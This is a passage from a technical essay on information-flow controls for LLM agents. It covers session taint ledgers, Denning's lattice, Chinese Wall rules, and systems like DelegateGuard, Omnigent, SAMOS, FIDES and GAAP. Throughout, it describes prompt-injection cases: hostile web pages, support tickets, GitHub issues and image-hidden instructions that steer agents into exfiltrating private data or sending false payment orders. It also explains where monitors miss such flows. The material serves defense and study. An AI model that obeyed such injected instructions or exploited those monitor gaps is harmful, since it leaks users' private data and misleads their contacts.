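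The researchers also tested a monitor that blocked any message containing the test secret. It stopped every leak in a set of 26 attacks but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending confidential material to the right person. DelegateGuard blocked none of the legitimate tasks and let through three leaks, the same number as a simple list of permitted destinations. In ten further cases, the user had canceled the task or the agent tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them all.

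The protection depends on granting permissions carefully. When the tested permissions included one unnecessary outside destination, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Other mistakes, such as leaving out permission to transmit, blocked every legitimate task.

It also depends on accurate labels. Data sources such as the mail connector are meant to attach the labels, which must stay attached when a model rewrites the text. In the set of 26 attacks, however, the agent declared its own labels and could leave one out. If the model in the morning job turns a private note into a remark about delivery times, the system has to record that the remark came from the note.

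### Do capabilities cure confused deputies?

DelegateGuard calls its grants capabilities, and Hardy originally proposed capabilities as the cure for confused deputies. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) tested that claim mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks, and prove that capabilities prevent some of these attacks but not all.

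Their model is a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and every piece of code runs with a certain level of authority. The attacker can insert code at one point in a program and wants to change certain locations. Let $E_c(r)$ be the final content of location $r$ when the attacker inserts code $c$. Let $A_c(r)$ be its final content when $c$ runs alone, with only the attacker's authority. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every $c$ and every location $r$ that the attacker wants to change,

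$$\big(\forall c'\;\; E_{c'}(r) = E_c(r)\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \big(\exists c''\;\; A_{c''}(r) = E_c(r)\big)$$

The condition on the left means the attacker has no influence over the location, and the one on the right means the attacker could have produced the same content without the deputy.

Capabilities prevent the attack on Hardy's compiler, in which the attacker chose a target he had no right to write to. But a deputy may hold its own capability for a protected location and copy text there from a place where the attacker can write. The attacker then controls the content without naming the target. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection through a web server, which passes hostile input to a database. In another of their examples, the attacker's input only determines which of two fixed values the deputy writes, and capabilities don't prevent that either.

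The morning job has the same structure even when the recipient is fixed. The agent program has permission to email the colleague, and the page supplies text for the email. The page's author can influence the message but could not send it from the manager's account, so neither condition holds.

Capabilities do prevent every attack in the model if neither the deputy's code nor the program's initial memory contains a capability for a location that the attacker wants to change but can't write to directly. The researchers say these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. In the morning job, a comparable rule would bar the agent from holding the manager's permission to send mail.

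Even without those restrictions, full provenance tracking prevents every attack in the model. It labels each value according to the least trusted sources that influenced it, including sources that only affected which branch of the program ran. It then blocks any write to a protected location if the value's label is too low. This tracking takes more computing time and blocks some harmless programs.

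The definition covers even the ordinary morning summary, because the supplier influences that email too. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer "endorse" a step, which exempts it from the definition. In their version of the compiler story, the compiler writes each user's charges to the billing file, and users can legitimately affect the amount by submitting a longer program. The manager could endorse the step that emails the summary, but the exemption would also cover a false payment order.

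Rajani and colleagues read earlier work, including that of Miller and colleagues, as suggesting that capabilities make confused-deputy attacks impossible. A defender of capabilities could reply that the original argument was about how programs refer to resources, and that the proof supports it for attacks that depend on the choice of target. On this view, a deputy that writes bad text in the right place has bad information but isn't confused about its authority. The formal model also includes only one central property of capability systems, that anyone who obtains a capability has the authority to use it, and programmers can build further safeguards on top of it. These are fair limits on the result, but classifying the false payment order as something other than a confused-deputy attack would not prevent it.

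### The Handle-Capability Protocol

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tests whether the form of the permission system matters. Liu's Handle-Capability Protocol checks each call and can keep sensitive data out of the model's context by giving the model a handle, a reference it can pass to a permitted tool without seeing the data.

Liu compared this with a separately written gateway that enforced the same rules through access-control lists. The rules cover, among other things, who is making the call, which resource it will actually reach, and whether someone has already used a one-time approval. The main test used 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate workflows, so it measured the checks rather than how readily a model follows hostile text.

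| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool connections without these checks | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Text scanning, ownership checks and approval prompts, with prompts accepted | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| The same controls, with high-risk prompts declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| Handle-Capability Protocol | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Gateway with access-control lists | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

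The protocol and the gateway scored equally, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the software design that enforced them. The perfect scores are less informative about other attacks, because Liu built the test around properties that both systems were designed to enforce.

Liu also ran live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. The model gpt-6.1-sol never attempted the attacker's goal. Without protection, deepseek-v4-pro achieved it four times. The two systems blocked all ten calls it later made toward such goals.

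Agents completed fewer legitimate tasks under the narrow permissions. Liu derived the permissions from the benchmark's reference solutions, so an agent could be refused if it chose a different date or title. In a follow-up with three other models and no hostile text, agents completed the user's task in 68 of 69 sessions without restrictions, 60 of 68 with the gateway, and 59 of 67 with the protocol.

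### Checks that remember nothing

Liu's tests on real tool servers show more directly what a per-call check misses. A script made fixed sequences of calls under several kinds of control, including a session budget, which records that the agent has read a sensitive source and limits where it may send anything afterward. The table shows some of the results.

| Sequence | Per-call checks | Session budget | Handles |
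|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a forbidden file | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a secret and copy it to a permitted web address | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send a secret that the caller already knows | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret whose label is missing to a permitted file | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

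The per-call checks let the agent copy the secret because it had permission to read the source and write to the destination. The session budget prevented this but also blocked an unrelated note, because it tracked only whether the agent had read a secret, not whether the note contained it. Handles avoided both problems by hiding the secret from the caller. They would work for the manager's private mail, which the job never needs, but not for the supplier's page, which the model has to read to summarize.

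Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision at each tool call needs both a record of who gave authority to whom and a separate record of where content came from. ScopeGate uses neither kind of record to judge the text of an email. DelegateGuard tracks grants and revocations, but it relies on labels to identify where content came from.

A check with no memory is a function $D(c, P)$, where $c$ is the proposed call with all its values and $P$ is the policy. It returns the same result for the same call, whatever the agent did earlier. To take that history into account, the check needs a third input, $H$, that records it.

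A check that examines only the outgoing email cannot always distinguish a leak from public news, because the difference can lie in what the agent read before writing it. Suppose an agent emails a summary of a supplier's web page and includes the news that a colleague's office may close. That sentence repeats public news if the agent took it from a newspaper report mentioned on the page, but it reveals a secret if there is no such report and the agent took it from the manager's private notes. The email can be identical in both cases, so the check must allow both or refuse both, even if it examines every word.

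## How does a shared record of what the agent has read expose the combination?

The missing input can be as small as a list of the kinds of content the agent has taken in so far. The program that executes the tool calls can keep this list and check it before the agent sends anything out. "Exposure ledger" is a descriptive name for such a list, and people who build or study these records also use the terms session taint, session tracking and provenance state.

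### The rule

A ledger for the morning job needs two labels. *Untrusted* marks content that someone outside the manager's company could have written, and *private* marks content that the manager would not want to pass on without deciding to. Let $L$ be the set of labels in the ledger, and let $\mathrm{labels}(r)$ be the labels on a piece of content $r$ that enters the model's context. The program follows three rules:

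1. When the session starts, $L = \varnothing$.
2. After each read, $L \leftarrow L \cup \mathrm{labels}(r)$.
3. Before each outbound action, a policy examines $L$, the tool and the recipient. It then allows the call, holds it for approval or refuses it.

Reads include tool call results and anything else the program loads into the context, such as a saved note. The labels depend on where the content came from, so the ledger works even if nobody recognizes an attack. Every page that `fetch_page` returns counts as untrusted, even when it lists only box prices.

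A two-condition policy holds an outbound action if $L$ contains *untrusted*. A three-condition policy holds it only if $L$ contains both *untrusted* and *private*. The three conditions together match Willison's lethal trifecta, except that the trifecta concerns what an agent can do, while the ledger records what it has done in this session.

The program adds labels but never removes them automatically. Once a page is in the model's context, any later output may depend on it, and nobody can reliably tell from the output whether it does.

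Deleting the page's text afterward would not help much. By then the model may have written a summary, chosen a search term or saved a note under the page's influence. Condensing the agent's history to save space has the same problem, because the condensed version may depend on anything in the original. A new session with an empty context can start with an empty record, but any saved notes the program loads must keep their labels.

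### The four runs under two policies

The table shows the ledger across the four runs of the morning job, assuming the agent has a saved note only in Run 4.

| Run | Step | Ledger after the step | Two-condition policy | Three-condition policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ordinary summary | `fetch_page` | untrusted | Allow | Allow |
| | `send_mail` | untrusted | Hold | Allow |
| 2: a stranger's message | `fetch_page` | untrusted | Allow | Allow |
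| | `send_mail` | untrusted | Hold | Allow |
| 3: private mail sent to a stranger | `fetch_page` | untrusted | Allow | Allow |
| | `search_mail` | untrusted, private | No check | No check |
| | `send_mail` | untrusted, private | Hold | Hold |
| 4: an accidental leak | Load the saved note | private | No check | No check |
| | `fetch_page` | untrusted, private | Allow | Allow |
| | `send_mail` | untrusted, private | Hold | Hold |

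`fetch_page` is both a read and an outbound action. The program checks the call before the page arrives, when the ledger does not yet contain *untrusted*, so both policies allow it. If the agent in Run 3 tried to fetch a second address after searching the mailbox, both policies would hold that call, so the ledger also covers leaks through web addresses.

The three-condition policy allows the ordinary summary but, like the trifecta, also allows the false payment order. The two-condition policy stops the false payment order but also holds the summary every morning.

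Both policies hold the email in Run 4, but partly by luck. Nobody attacked the agent, and the policies hold the email only because the agent had also read a public page. If it had written to the colleague from its notes alone, both would have allowed the email. A policy meant to catch accidents would have to hold outgoing private content even when the agent has read nothing untrusted.

Memory also makes the more lenient policy less useful. If the program loads the note about the office every morning, the ledger contains *private* before the agent does anything, so the three-condition policy holds every summary too.

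The ledger can distinguish some cases that look identical to any check of the email alone. Suppose again that an email mentions the possible closure of the colleague's office. If the agent took the news from a report on the supplier's page, the ledger contains only *untrusted*. If the agent took it from the manager's notes, the ledger also contains *private*, so the three-condition policy treats the two emails differently even if their wording is identical. This works only if the notes were not in the agent's context in the first case.

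### Separate ledgers for the web and mail tools

The web tool and the mail tool might each keep a separate ledger, for example if different companies wrote them. The table shows what each ledger would then contain just before the agent sends the email. It assumes that the mailbox search in Run 3 returns only messages written inside the company.

| Run | Web tool's ledger | Mail tool's ledger | Shared ledger |
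|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | untrusted | empty | untrusted |
| 3 | untrusted | private | untrusted, private |
| 4 | untrusted | empty | untrusted, private |

The mail tool would send the email in all four runs under either policy, because its own ledger never contains *untrusted*. The web tool's ledger records that it read a public page, as the manager set it up to do. Both ledgers are accurate and look harmless.

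Neither tool's own record shows the combination of reading the web and sending email, because a page's influence reaches the mail tool through the model's context, which neither tool can inspect. The program that runs the agent handles every tool result and every proposed call, so it can keep a shared record that covers both tools.

Better labels would help the mail tool in some cases. If the search returned a message from an outsider, that message should carry both labels, and the mail tool could then hold the email using only its own ledger. The mail tool would still miss the false payment order, because in that run it reads nothing before it sends.

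### What a held email proves

The ordinary summary and the false payment order leave identical entries in the ledger. If they also go to the same colleague, the policy receives the same inputs and has to make the same decision for both. The ledger records what could have influenced an email, so a held email is not proof of an attack.

Under the two-condition policy, a hold is not even evidence of one. Let $A$ mean that hostile text changed the email, and let $F$ mean that the policy held it. The policy holds the email every morning, so $P(F \mid A) = P(F \mid \text{not } A) = 1$, and by Bayes' rule

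$$P(A \mid F) = P(A)$$

A hold should not make the manager more suspicious of an email. It is useful because it delays the email until a person or some other check has examined it.

A hold under the three-condition policy can be more informative. If the morning job has no saved notes, the agent reads nothing private on an ordinary day, so a hold means it has done something unusual, such as searching the mailbox. A hold is not more informative when the job has a legitimate reason to read mail, such as preparing a daily digest of the inbox. Liu's session budget had a similar weakness when it refused the unrelated note.

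### Denning's lattice and the low-water mark

The ledger applies ideas that computer scientists developed in the 1970s. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observed that most access controls decide who may open a file but not where the information may go next. Her model gives every object, such as a file or a variable, a security class. A relation written $\rightarrow$ says which classes may flow into which others, and an operator written $\oplus$ combines classes. If a program computes a value from objects $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and stores it in $b$, the flow is secure only if

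$$\underline{a_1} \oplus \cdots \oplus \underline{a_n} \rightarrow \underline{b}$$

where $\underline{a}$ is the class of $a$. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each class is a set of those three properties. Combining two classes means taking their union. Information may flow only into an object whose class includes all the properties of the information.

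The exposure ledger does the same with two properties, treating everything in the model's context as an input to whatever the model writes next. Denning also allowed a running program to have its own class, which could depend on the classes of information it had accessed. In one system she discusses, that class combined the classes of everything the program had read, and it could never go down. Another system let a stored object's class fall when less sensitive data replaced its contents, but not the class of the running program. An agent is similar because the agent's program can overwrite a file but cannot undo the model's exposure to a page.

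In Denning's model, information can also flow without being copied, so copying is the wrong thing to look for. The statement "if $a = 0$ then $b := 0$" copies nothing from $a$ into $b$. But if $b$ was not zero beforehand, anyone who reads $b$ afterward can tell whether $a$ was zero. Denning calls this an implicit flow. A web page can affect an email in the same way by leading the model to choose one recipient or stock phrase over another. A filter that searched the email for text from the page would find nothing, but the ledger would still contain *untrusted*.

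Her account of two programs that track their classes separately is directly relevant to the choice between one ledger and several. The first program sets $c$ to false, then sets it to true if a secret value $a$ is false. The second sets $b$ to false, then sets it to true if $c$ is false. The final value of $b$ always equals $a$. But when $a$ is true, the first program never changes $c$ after reading the secret, so $c$ keeps the lowest class. The second program then gives $b$ the lowest class too, which marks a copy of the secret as public.

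Each program's class can only rise, but the two classes are independent, and the system discards the first one when the first program ends. Denning's fix raises the class of every object that the first program could have changed, whether or not it did. A single class shared by both programs would also work in this example, because everything written after the first program read $a$ would carry the class of $a$.

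Scheduled jobs can fail the same way. Suppose one job reads the supplier's page and saves a file only if prices have risen. A later job finds no file and emails the colleague that nothing has changed. The later job has read nothing labeled *untrusted*, yet the page determined what the email says.

Denning's model requires that if two classes may each flow to a recipient, their combination may too. The two-condition policy satisfies this requirement. The three-condition policy doesn't, because it allows an email after the agent has read only a public page or only private notes, but holds it after the agent has read both. The trifecta is therefore not a rule about secrecy in Denning's sense. The page and notes together are no more secret than the notes alone, but the combination is dangerous because the page's author may get to decide which private material goes where.

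Military research from the same decade applied a similar idea to integrity, meaning protection against improper changes. Under the low-water mark policy, a program $s$ has an integrity level $il(s)$, which can fall when it reads an object $o$:

$$il(s) \leftarrow \min\big(il(s),\, il(o)\big)$$

The program may then modify only objects at or below its own level. With two levels, this is essentially the two-condition policy. Reading a public page lowers the agent to the page's level, so it can no longer send mail from the manager's account.

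The policy's main drawback, clear from the start, is that a program can lock itself out of something it needs by reading low-integrity material, and only a restart restores access. The morning job would lock itself out with its first call. One alternative was to forbid the program from reading low-integrity material at all, which would rule out the supplier's page. Another was to block nothing and record the lowest integrity level that could have influenced each object. With this version, a manager would receive her summaries without interruption and have a record of which ones a stranger could have influenced, but she would find out only after they had been sent.

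### Rules that depend on history

A market analyst who holds inside information about one company must not advise its competitor, so financial firms had reason to make access depend on what someone has already seen. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this requirement into a rule that a computer could enforce. The policy sorts files by company and groups competing companies into conflict of interest classes. The computer keeps a matrix $N$, in which $N(u, r)$ is true if user $u$ has accessed file $r$. A user may open a new file if it belongs to a company whose files they have already opened, or to a conflict class in which they have opened no files.

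An analyst may at first open any company's files. Once she opens Oil Company A's files, she may still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. If she had started with Oil Company B, she would be barred from Oil Company A's files instead. A fixed table of permissions can't express this rule, because what she may open depends on what she has already opened.

Brewer and Nash describe a firm that wants one analyst to cover for a sick colleague. The firm can safely give her the colleague's files only if she has not already opened a competitor's. The standard military model of the time used fixed labels for users and files, and did not record which files a user had already opened. Permission systems for agents have the same gap when they store what an agent may do but not what it has read.

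They also warn against keeping a separate history for each combination of user and program. An analyst could then open one oil company's files in one program and its competitor's in another, and neither history would contain a conflict. Separate histories for the web tool and the mail tool would fail in much the same way.

*History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) applied the idea to programs that a browser downloads and runs. Browsers at the time tended to trust such a program fully or confine it so tightly that many useful programs could not work. The paper proposed basing a program's permissions on its behavior instead. Under one of its policies, a program may read local files or open network connections, but once it has done one, it can't do the other. This prevents a program from reading a file and then sending the contents away, whoever wrote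 it.

Deeds, their system for Java, runs a short piece of code called a handler whenever a program requests a protected resource. The handler updates a history and checks the request against it. Handlers that belong to the same policy share a history. The file-and-network rule depends on this sharing, because the handler for connections has to check whether the program has opened a file.

Earlier work had found that common Java programs crossed between protection domains about 30,000 times per second of processor time, so checking a full log at each request would have been too slow. The file-and-network rule needs only two true-or-false values. An exposure ledger with two labels is just as small, and an agent makes far fewer calls, so keeping one takes negligible computation compared with running the model.

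Edjlali and colleagues add two conditions that also apply to agents. The rule holds only if the system can intercept every request made by the program or on its behalf. The history must also outlast a single program. Otherwise, an attacker could run several programs in sequence, each making only permitted requests.

The rules in these two papers can block a read, whereas the ledger policies act only when data is about to leave. In the morning job, a rule that kept web pages and private material apart would block the mailbox search in Run 3, and the agent could still send its summary. In Run 4, the agent loads a private note first, so the same rule would block the supplier's page and the colleague would get no summary.

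### Labels in operating systems

Operating system researchers later moved such labels below the application. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) describes a system whose kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, enforces labels on communication between processes. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) describes a system with strict information-flow control that requires no fully trusted code apart from the kernel. Later work added per-process controls to existing operating systems, with a monitor outside the kernel that covers ordinary pipes, sockets and files. The program that runs an agent has a position similar to that monitor's, between the model and the tools.

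These systems assume that an application may be faulty or hostile, so they do not rely on it to maintain its own label. An agent's ledger needs the same protection, because if the model kept it as a note in its own context, a hostile page could cause the model to omit entries.

Labels on whole processes can also spread too far. A question in the University of Washington's *HiStar* course notes describes a web server that takes on Alice's secrecy tag to read her files. If the server then served other users and collected their tags too, its label might soon prevent it from sending anything to anyone. The notes call this over-tainting. Asbestos addresses this by creating isolated contexts within a process, so that one process can work for several users without mixing their data. The same tradeoff arises when one agent process hosts several sessions, because its ledger can either miss connections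 or fill up with labels from unrelated work.

### Checking the tool list or recording the run

The manager could also look for the dangerous combination before the job runs. Let $T$ be the set of tools the agent holds, and let $\mathrm{labels}(t)$ be all the labels that the results of tool $t$ might carry. If nothing else enters the context, the ledger can never contain more than

$$L_{\max} = \bigcup_{t \in T} \mathrm{labels}(t)$$

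For the morning job, $L_{\max}$ contains both labels because the agent has `search_mail`. A check of the tool list would therefore flag the job under either policy, although the agent never searches the mailbox on an ordinary day. If the manager removed `search_mail` and the agent had no saved notes, the job would pass the three-condition policy before it runs.

Denning compared the two approaches for ordinary programs and favored having the compiler check each flow before the program runs, partly because this adds no work at run time and partly because refusals can themselves leak information. A program could convey a secret number by deliberately causing that many violations, if its author could later read the log of refused operations. An agent with a ledger can have a smaller version of this problem. Suppose the morning job has no saved notes, and the program adds *private* only when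 a mailbox search returns a message. A hostile page could tell the agent to search for "merger" before sending the summary. Under the three-condition policy, the program would hold the summary if any message matched and send it on time if none did, so anyone waiting for it could learn whether the mailbox had a match. Adding *private* after every search, even an empty one, would prevent this leak.

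However, Denning's compiler could check a program in advance because the program's text specified its flows and its author had declared a class for every object. An agent has no such text, because the model chooses its calls during the run, after reading the page. A check made in advance can therefore cover only which tools are available.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives an example in which checking tools one at a time is not enough. ToolGuardian vets each tool before an agent may use it, then checks each call while the agent works. In the example, one tool reads records from a database and the other updates projects on GitHub. The vetting rule rejects any tool that both reads sensitive data and communicates with an outside service. Neither tool does both, so ToolGuardian admits them.

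The agent's task permits the database read and the GitHub update, so each call also passes its own check. ToolGuardian then applies a further rule to the sequence. It blocks the workflow if a sensitive read comes before an external update and the policy makes no exception for that flow:

$$\mathrm{read}(i) \wedge \mathrm{send}(j) \wedge i \prec j \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{exception} \Rightarrow \mathrm{block}$$

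Here $i \prec j$ means that call $i$ comes before call $j$. The paper describes the danger as database records flowing to GitHub, but this rule checks only the order of the calls, so, like the ledger, it would also block an update that contained nothing from the database.

ToolGuardian never vets a job's tools as a set. Doing so would find the combination before the run, but it would also flag jobs in which no data could leak. The table applies the three kinds of check to the same pair of tools. ToolGuardian works through only the top row, and the other rows follow from the rules.

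| What the agent does | Each tool alone | Tool list as a set | Record of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the database, then updates GitHub | Allow | Flag | Flag |
| Updates GitHub, then reads the database | Allow | Flag | Allow |
| Updates GitHub only | Allow | Flag | Allow |

Ravindran and Deochake tested the run-time checks on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. They implemented the policy as logical rules, conventional code and instructions to a language model, and all three versions classified every scenario correctly. When they removed the rules about combinations from the conventional code, it still classified all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight longer ones.

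The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the policy does what they intended. The result with the rules removed is more informative because it shows that accurate checks of single calls did not make up for the missing history. All the workflows were short, and the researchers leave longer chains, delayed effects and data passed through intermediate files to future work.

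The example's sensitive-read rule also differs from both ledger policies because it doesn't require the agent to have read anything untrusted. It could therefore stop an accidental leak that involves no web page, but it would not stop the false payment order, in which the agent reads nothing sensitive.

One advantage of checking the tool list for a scheduled job is that the check can warn the manager in March, while she is setting up the job and can still remove a tool. A check during the run may hold the email at six in the morning, when she is asleep.

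## How widely must the record be shared, and what do existing systems miss?

The record has to cover everywhere a web page's influence can reach: the model's context, any other agent it messages, and any note, file or scheduled job it leaves behind. The records in existing systems range from one that covers a single session to one that covers memory and the scheduler. A longer-lasting record isn't always safer, because some systems record where private data has gone but not whether a stranger's text has influenced the agent.

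### Within one session

Omnigent, agent software from the data company Databricks, can keep this kind of record for a single session. *Innocent until combined*, by Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja, describes what is essentially the three-condition policy. A person lists in the agent's configuration which tools read private data, which read untrusted content and which send data out. When the agent reads something through a tool of either of the first two kinds, Omnigent gives the session a mark for that kind, which stays until the session ends. Once a session has both marks, Omnigent refuses every outbound call.

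In the demonstration, an agent answered customer support tickets. A hostile ticket contained a fake "account handling note" with instructions to look up the quarter's revenue and email a copy to an outside address. The agent followed these instructions when the policy was not in place. When it was, the agent still read the ticket and the revenue document, but the program blocked the email. In another run, a customer asked for a password-reset link. The agent needed no private data, and its reply went out.

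Sinha and colleagues present the password-reset run as evidence of no false positives, but a single run can't establish that. They describe the job as reading a ticket, looking up whatever the ticket requires and replying. If an honest ticket requires a confidential document, the session gets both marks and the customer gets no reply. The policy would also allow the false payment order, as any three-condition policy would.

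The policy has two smaller gaps. A lookup that finds nothing adds no mark. This avoids some needless blocks, but an attacker who learns that an email was blocked can infer that a search found something. Only tool calls add marks, so a saved note that the program loads directly into the context adds none.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs a fresh copy of the OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox and applies security policies to it. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but doesn't by itself record what the agent has read. A pull request in March 2026 proposed a session tracker for NemoClaw but was closed without being merged, so it doesn't show how such a tracker performs in use.

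### At a gateway

A session record covers only the traffic that passes through the component keeping it. An agent that uses MCP may connect to separate servers for the web and for mail. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, therefore puts the record in a gateway between the agent and all its tool servers.

In this system, called SAMOS, the developer or administrator gives each tool two confidentiality labels, each high or low. One is for what the tool reads, and the other is for the place it writes to. The gateway starts a session when the agent's software connects, normally at the low level, and updates the session's level after each call.

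The case study is a known attack on GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository. One issue contains a request for a new chapter about the author and their other projects. The agent searches the user's private repositories for this information and publishes it in the public one. With SAMOS, reading the public issue would mark the session as low, and the gateway would refuse the later attempt to read a private repository.

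Like Brewer and Nash's policy, SAMOS blocks the read itself. This is safer if someone has overlooked a way for data to leave, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that need both kinds of repository. Ntousakis suggests that an agent in a confidential session could leave the public reading to another agent in a separate session.

SAMOS has only one scale, confidentiality, which in this example also serves as a measure of trust. That works for a public repository, where strangers can write issues, but not for a mailbox, where a stranger's email is private but untrusted. If `search_mail` has a high label, reading a hostile message raises the session to high, and a search for more private mail breaks no rule. The label for `send_mail`, which can write to both colleagues and strangers, would then determine whether the stolen mail could leave. Ntousakis recognizes a similar problem with a GitHub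 tool that reads both public and private files, and suggests either having the tool report what it has read or splitting it in two.

The thesis reports no attack rates and assumes that the tools behave honestly. SAMOS also cannot observe a web reader built into the agent program if the reader's requests bypass the gateway.

### Inside the agent framework

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a richer set of labels, based on a research system called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. If an agent produces a result from sources $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the result is untrusted if any source was untrusted, and its permitted readers are

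$$R(\text{result}) = R(s_1) \cap \cdots \cap R(s_n)$$

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written to Alex. Once the agent has read both messages, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

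The rule prevents a leak with no attacker, as in Run 4 of the morning job. If only the manager may read her note about the office, then only she may read an email that the agent writes after loading the note. This restriction applies even if the agent never opened a web page, a case the three-condition policy misses. But it also applies to an email that mentions only box prices.

An experimental feature of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, keeps one label for the model's whole context. The feature updates the label after every tool result and attaches it to the next call, and Copilot CLI checks the label before running certain GitHub tools. The feature does not yet support other tool servers. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents, does similar work in code that runs before and after each tool call. Microsoft's account of these prototypes contains no measured attack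 rates.

How much the labels protect depends on the policy that uses them. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel works as follows:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, allow it if every member of the channel may read the content.
3. Otherwise, ask a person.

In the morning job, this policy would allow the false payment order, because the colleague may read anything that came from a public page. If the agent treated email from colleagues as trusted, the policy would also allow the sales figures to reach Marco in a channel. Microsoft also describes a stricter policy, under which untrusted data can never influence a consequential action. That policy would work much like the two-condition policy for the morning job.

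### Across several agents

When one agent reads the mail and another decides what to do about it, separate records for each agent can miss hostile text that passes from one to the other. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) puts the record in the MCP layer that handles every agent's tool calls.

The attack under study hides an instruction in an email signature's logo, either in the pixels or in the image's metadata. A scanner that looks for suspicious text finds none. Later, a tool decodes the image for an agent, which relays the instruction to another agent that can export passwords.

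The MCP layer creates a record for each tool result. If tool $t$ produced the result from inputs $I$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a list of decoding tools, the rule is

$$\text{untrusted} \iff t \in \mathcal{D} \ \text{ or some } i \in I \text{ is untrusted}$$

The layer signs each record with a secret key and gives the agent only a reference number. It also keeps a list of the untrusted results that have entered each execution context, which is roughly one agent's working session. Before a critical call, the layer traces the call's arguments back to their sources and checks the context's list. It refuses the call if it finds anything untrusted in either place, unless someone has cleared that item.

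One test showed why the context's list is needed. A hijacked agent called the export tool with a genuine, trusted value from a configuration file and left out the decoded instruction that had prompted the call. A verifier that checked only the submitted value allowed the export, but the full system refused it because the instruction was still on the context's list.

Yocam and colleagues tried 24 hidden instructions. All of them caused leaks in the undefended system, and 15 got past a keyword scanner. None succeeded against the ledger or against a simpler, unsigned tracker running in one process. The signatures mattered when a hostile relay forged a label and passed it to another system, where the verifier had no access to the ledger. Within one process, it may therefore be enough to keep the record where agents can't edit it.

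When one agent sent a message to another through the layer, the mark travelled with the message and the layer blocked the second agent's critical call. The record does not cover an agent that paraphrases the instruction and sends it outside the layer.

For the morning job, the list of decoding tools is the bigger problem. It covers tools that extract hidden data, read image metadata, decode Base64 or recognize text in images, but not a tool that returns an ordinary web page. Under the published rule, the supplier's page would count as trusted, and both the false payment order and the stolen mail would go out. Adding `fetch_page` to the list would close this gap, but it would also turn the rule into the two-condition policy, which causes a hold every morning.

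### Across separate tasks

An agent can send private data somewhere in one task and get it back in another. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an airline a passport number while checking a user in for a flight. Later, the user asks it to email the check-in confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, but a record that started empty for the new task would not show this.

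Their system, GAAP, keeps a permanent disclosure log, $D$. Each entry names a private item, the outside party that received it, the time, and the arguments of the tool call. When a later call $c$ brings data back from party $e$, GAAP gives the data the labels

$$\{c\} \cup \{x : (x, e) \in D \ \text{and } e \text{ may return } x\}$$

Someone can annotate a tool as never returning a particular item, such as a password. Without that annotation, GAAP assumes that the service may return everything it has received.

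GAAP performs the check in an interpreter, which runs the agent's plan one instruction at a time. The model writes the plan in a small language, and the interpreter tracks which private items each value depends on. Before a value leaves, GAAP looks up whether the user has allowed that recipient to receive those items. If the user hasn't decided, GAAP prompts them and can save the answer.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks. GAAP stopped all of them, while each attack succeeded against an unprotected agent in at least some tasks. Two other defenses, which relied on a model to judge calls or write a policy, each let five of the seven attacks succeed at least once. GAAP performed 10% worse than the unprotected agent on one of two outside benchmarks and about the same on the other. It took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28, which would matter little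 for an email not needed until morning. Across 100 tasks, remembering permissions cut questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task.

GAAP protects confidentiality but is not designed to protect integrity. It would need the manager's permission before sending private mail to a stranger. But once she had allowed text from the supplier's page to go to her colleague, it would send the false payment order. It might also miss the accidental leak if she had once approved sharing her notes file with the colleague, because it could apply that permission to the note about closing the office.

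The log also covers only what GAAP itself sends. If the manager uploads a document by hand and the agent later downloads it, GAAP labels the document as the result of that download and requires her approval before sending it on, but can't identify which private items it contains.

### Across memory, files and scheduled jobs

The defense that Maloyan and Namiot propose against sleeper channels has the widest reach. It records the origin of everything the model can see, including notes, files and skills. When an item $b$ arrives, the program gives it a tag $\tau(b)$ that names the channel, person and device it came from. If the agent derives something from items $b_1, \dots, b_n$, its recorded origins are the union of theirs:

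$$\Pi(f(b_1, \dots, b_n)) = \bigcup_i \big(\tau(b_i) \cup \Pi(b_i)\big)$$

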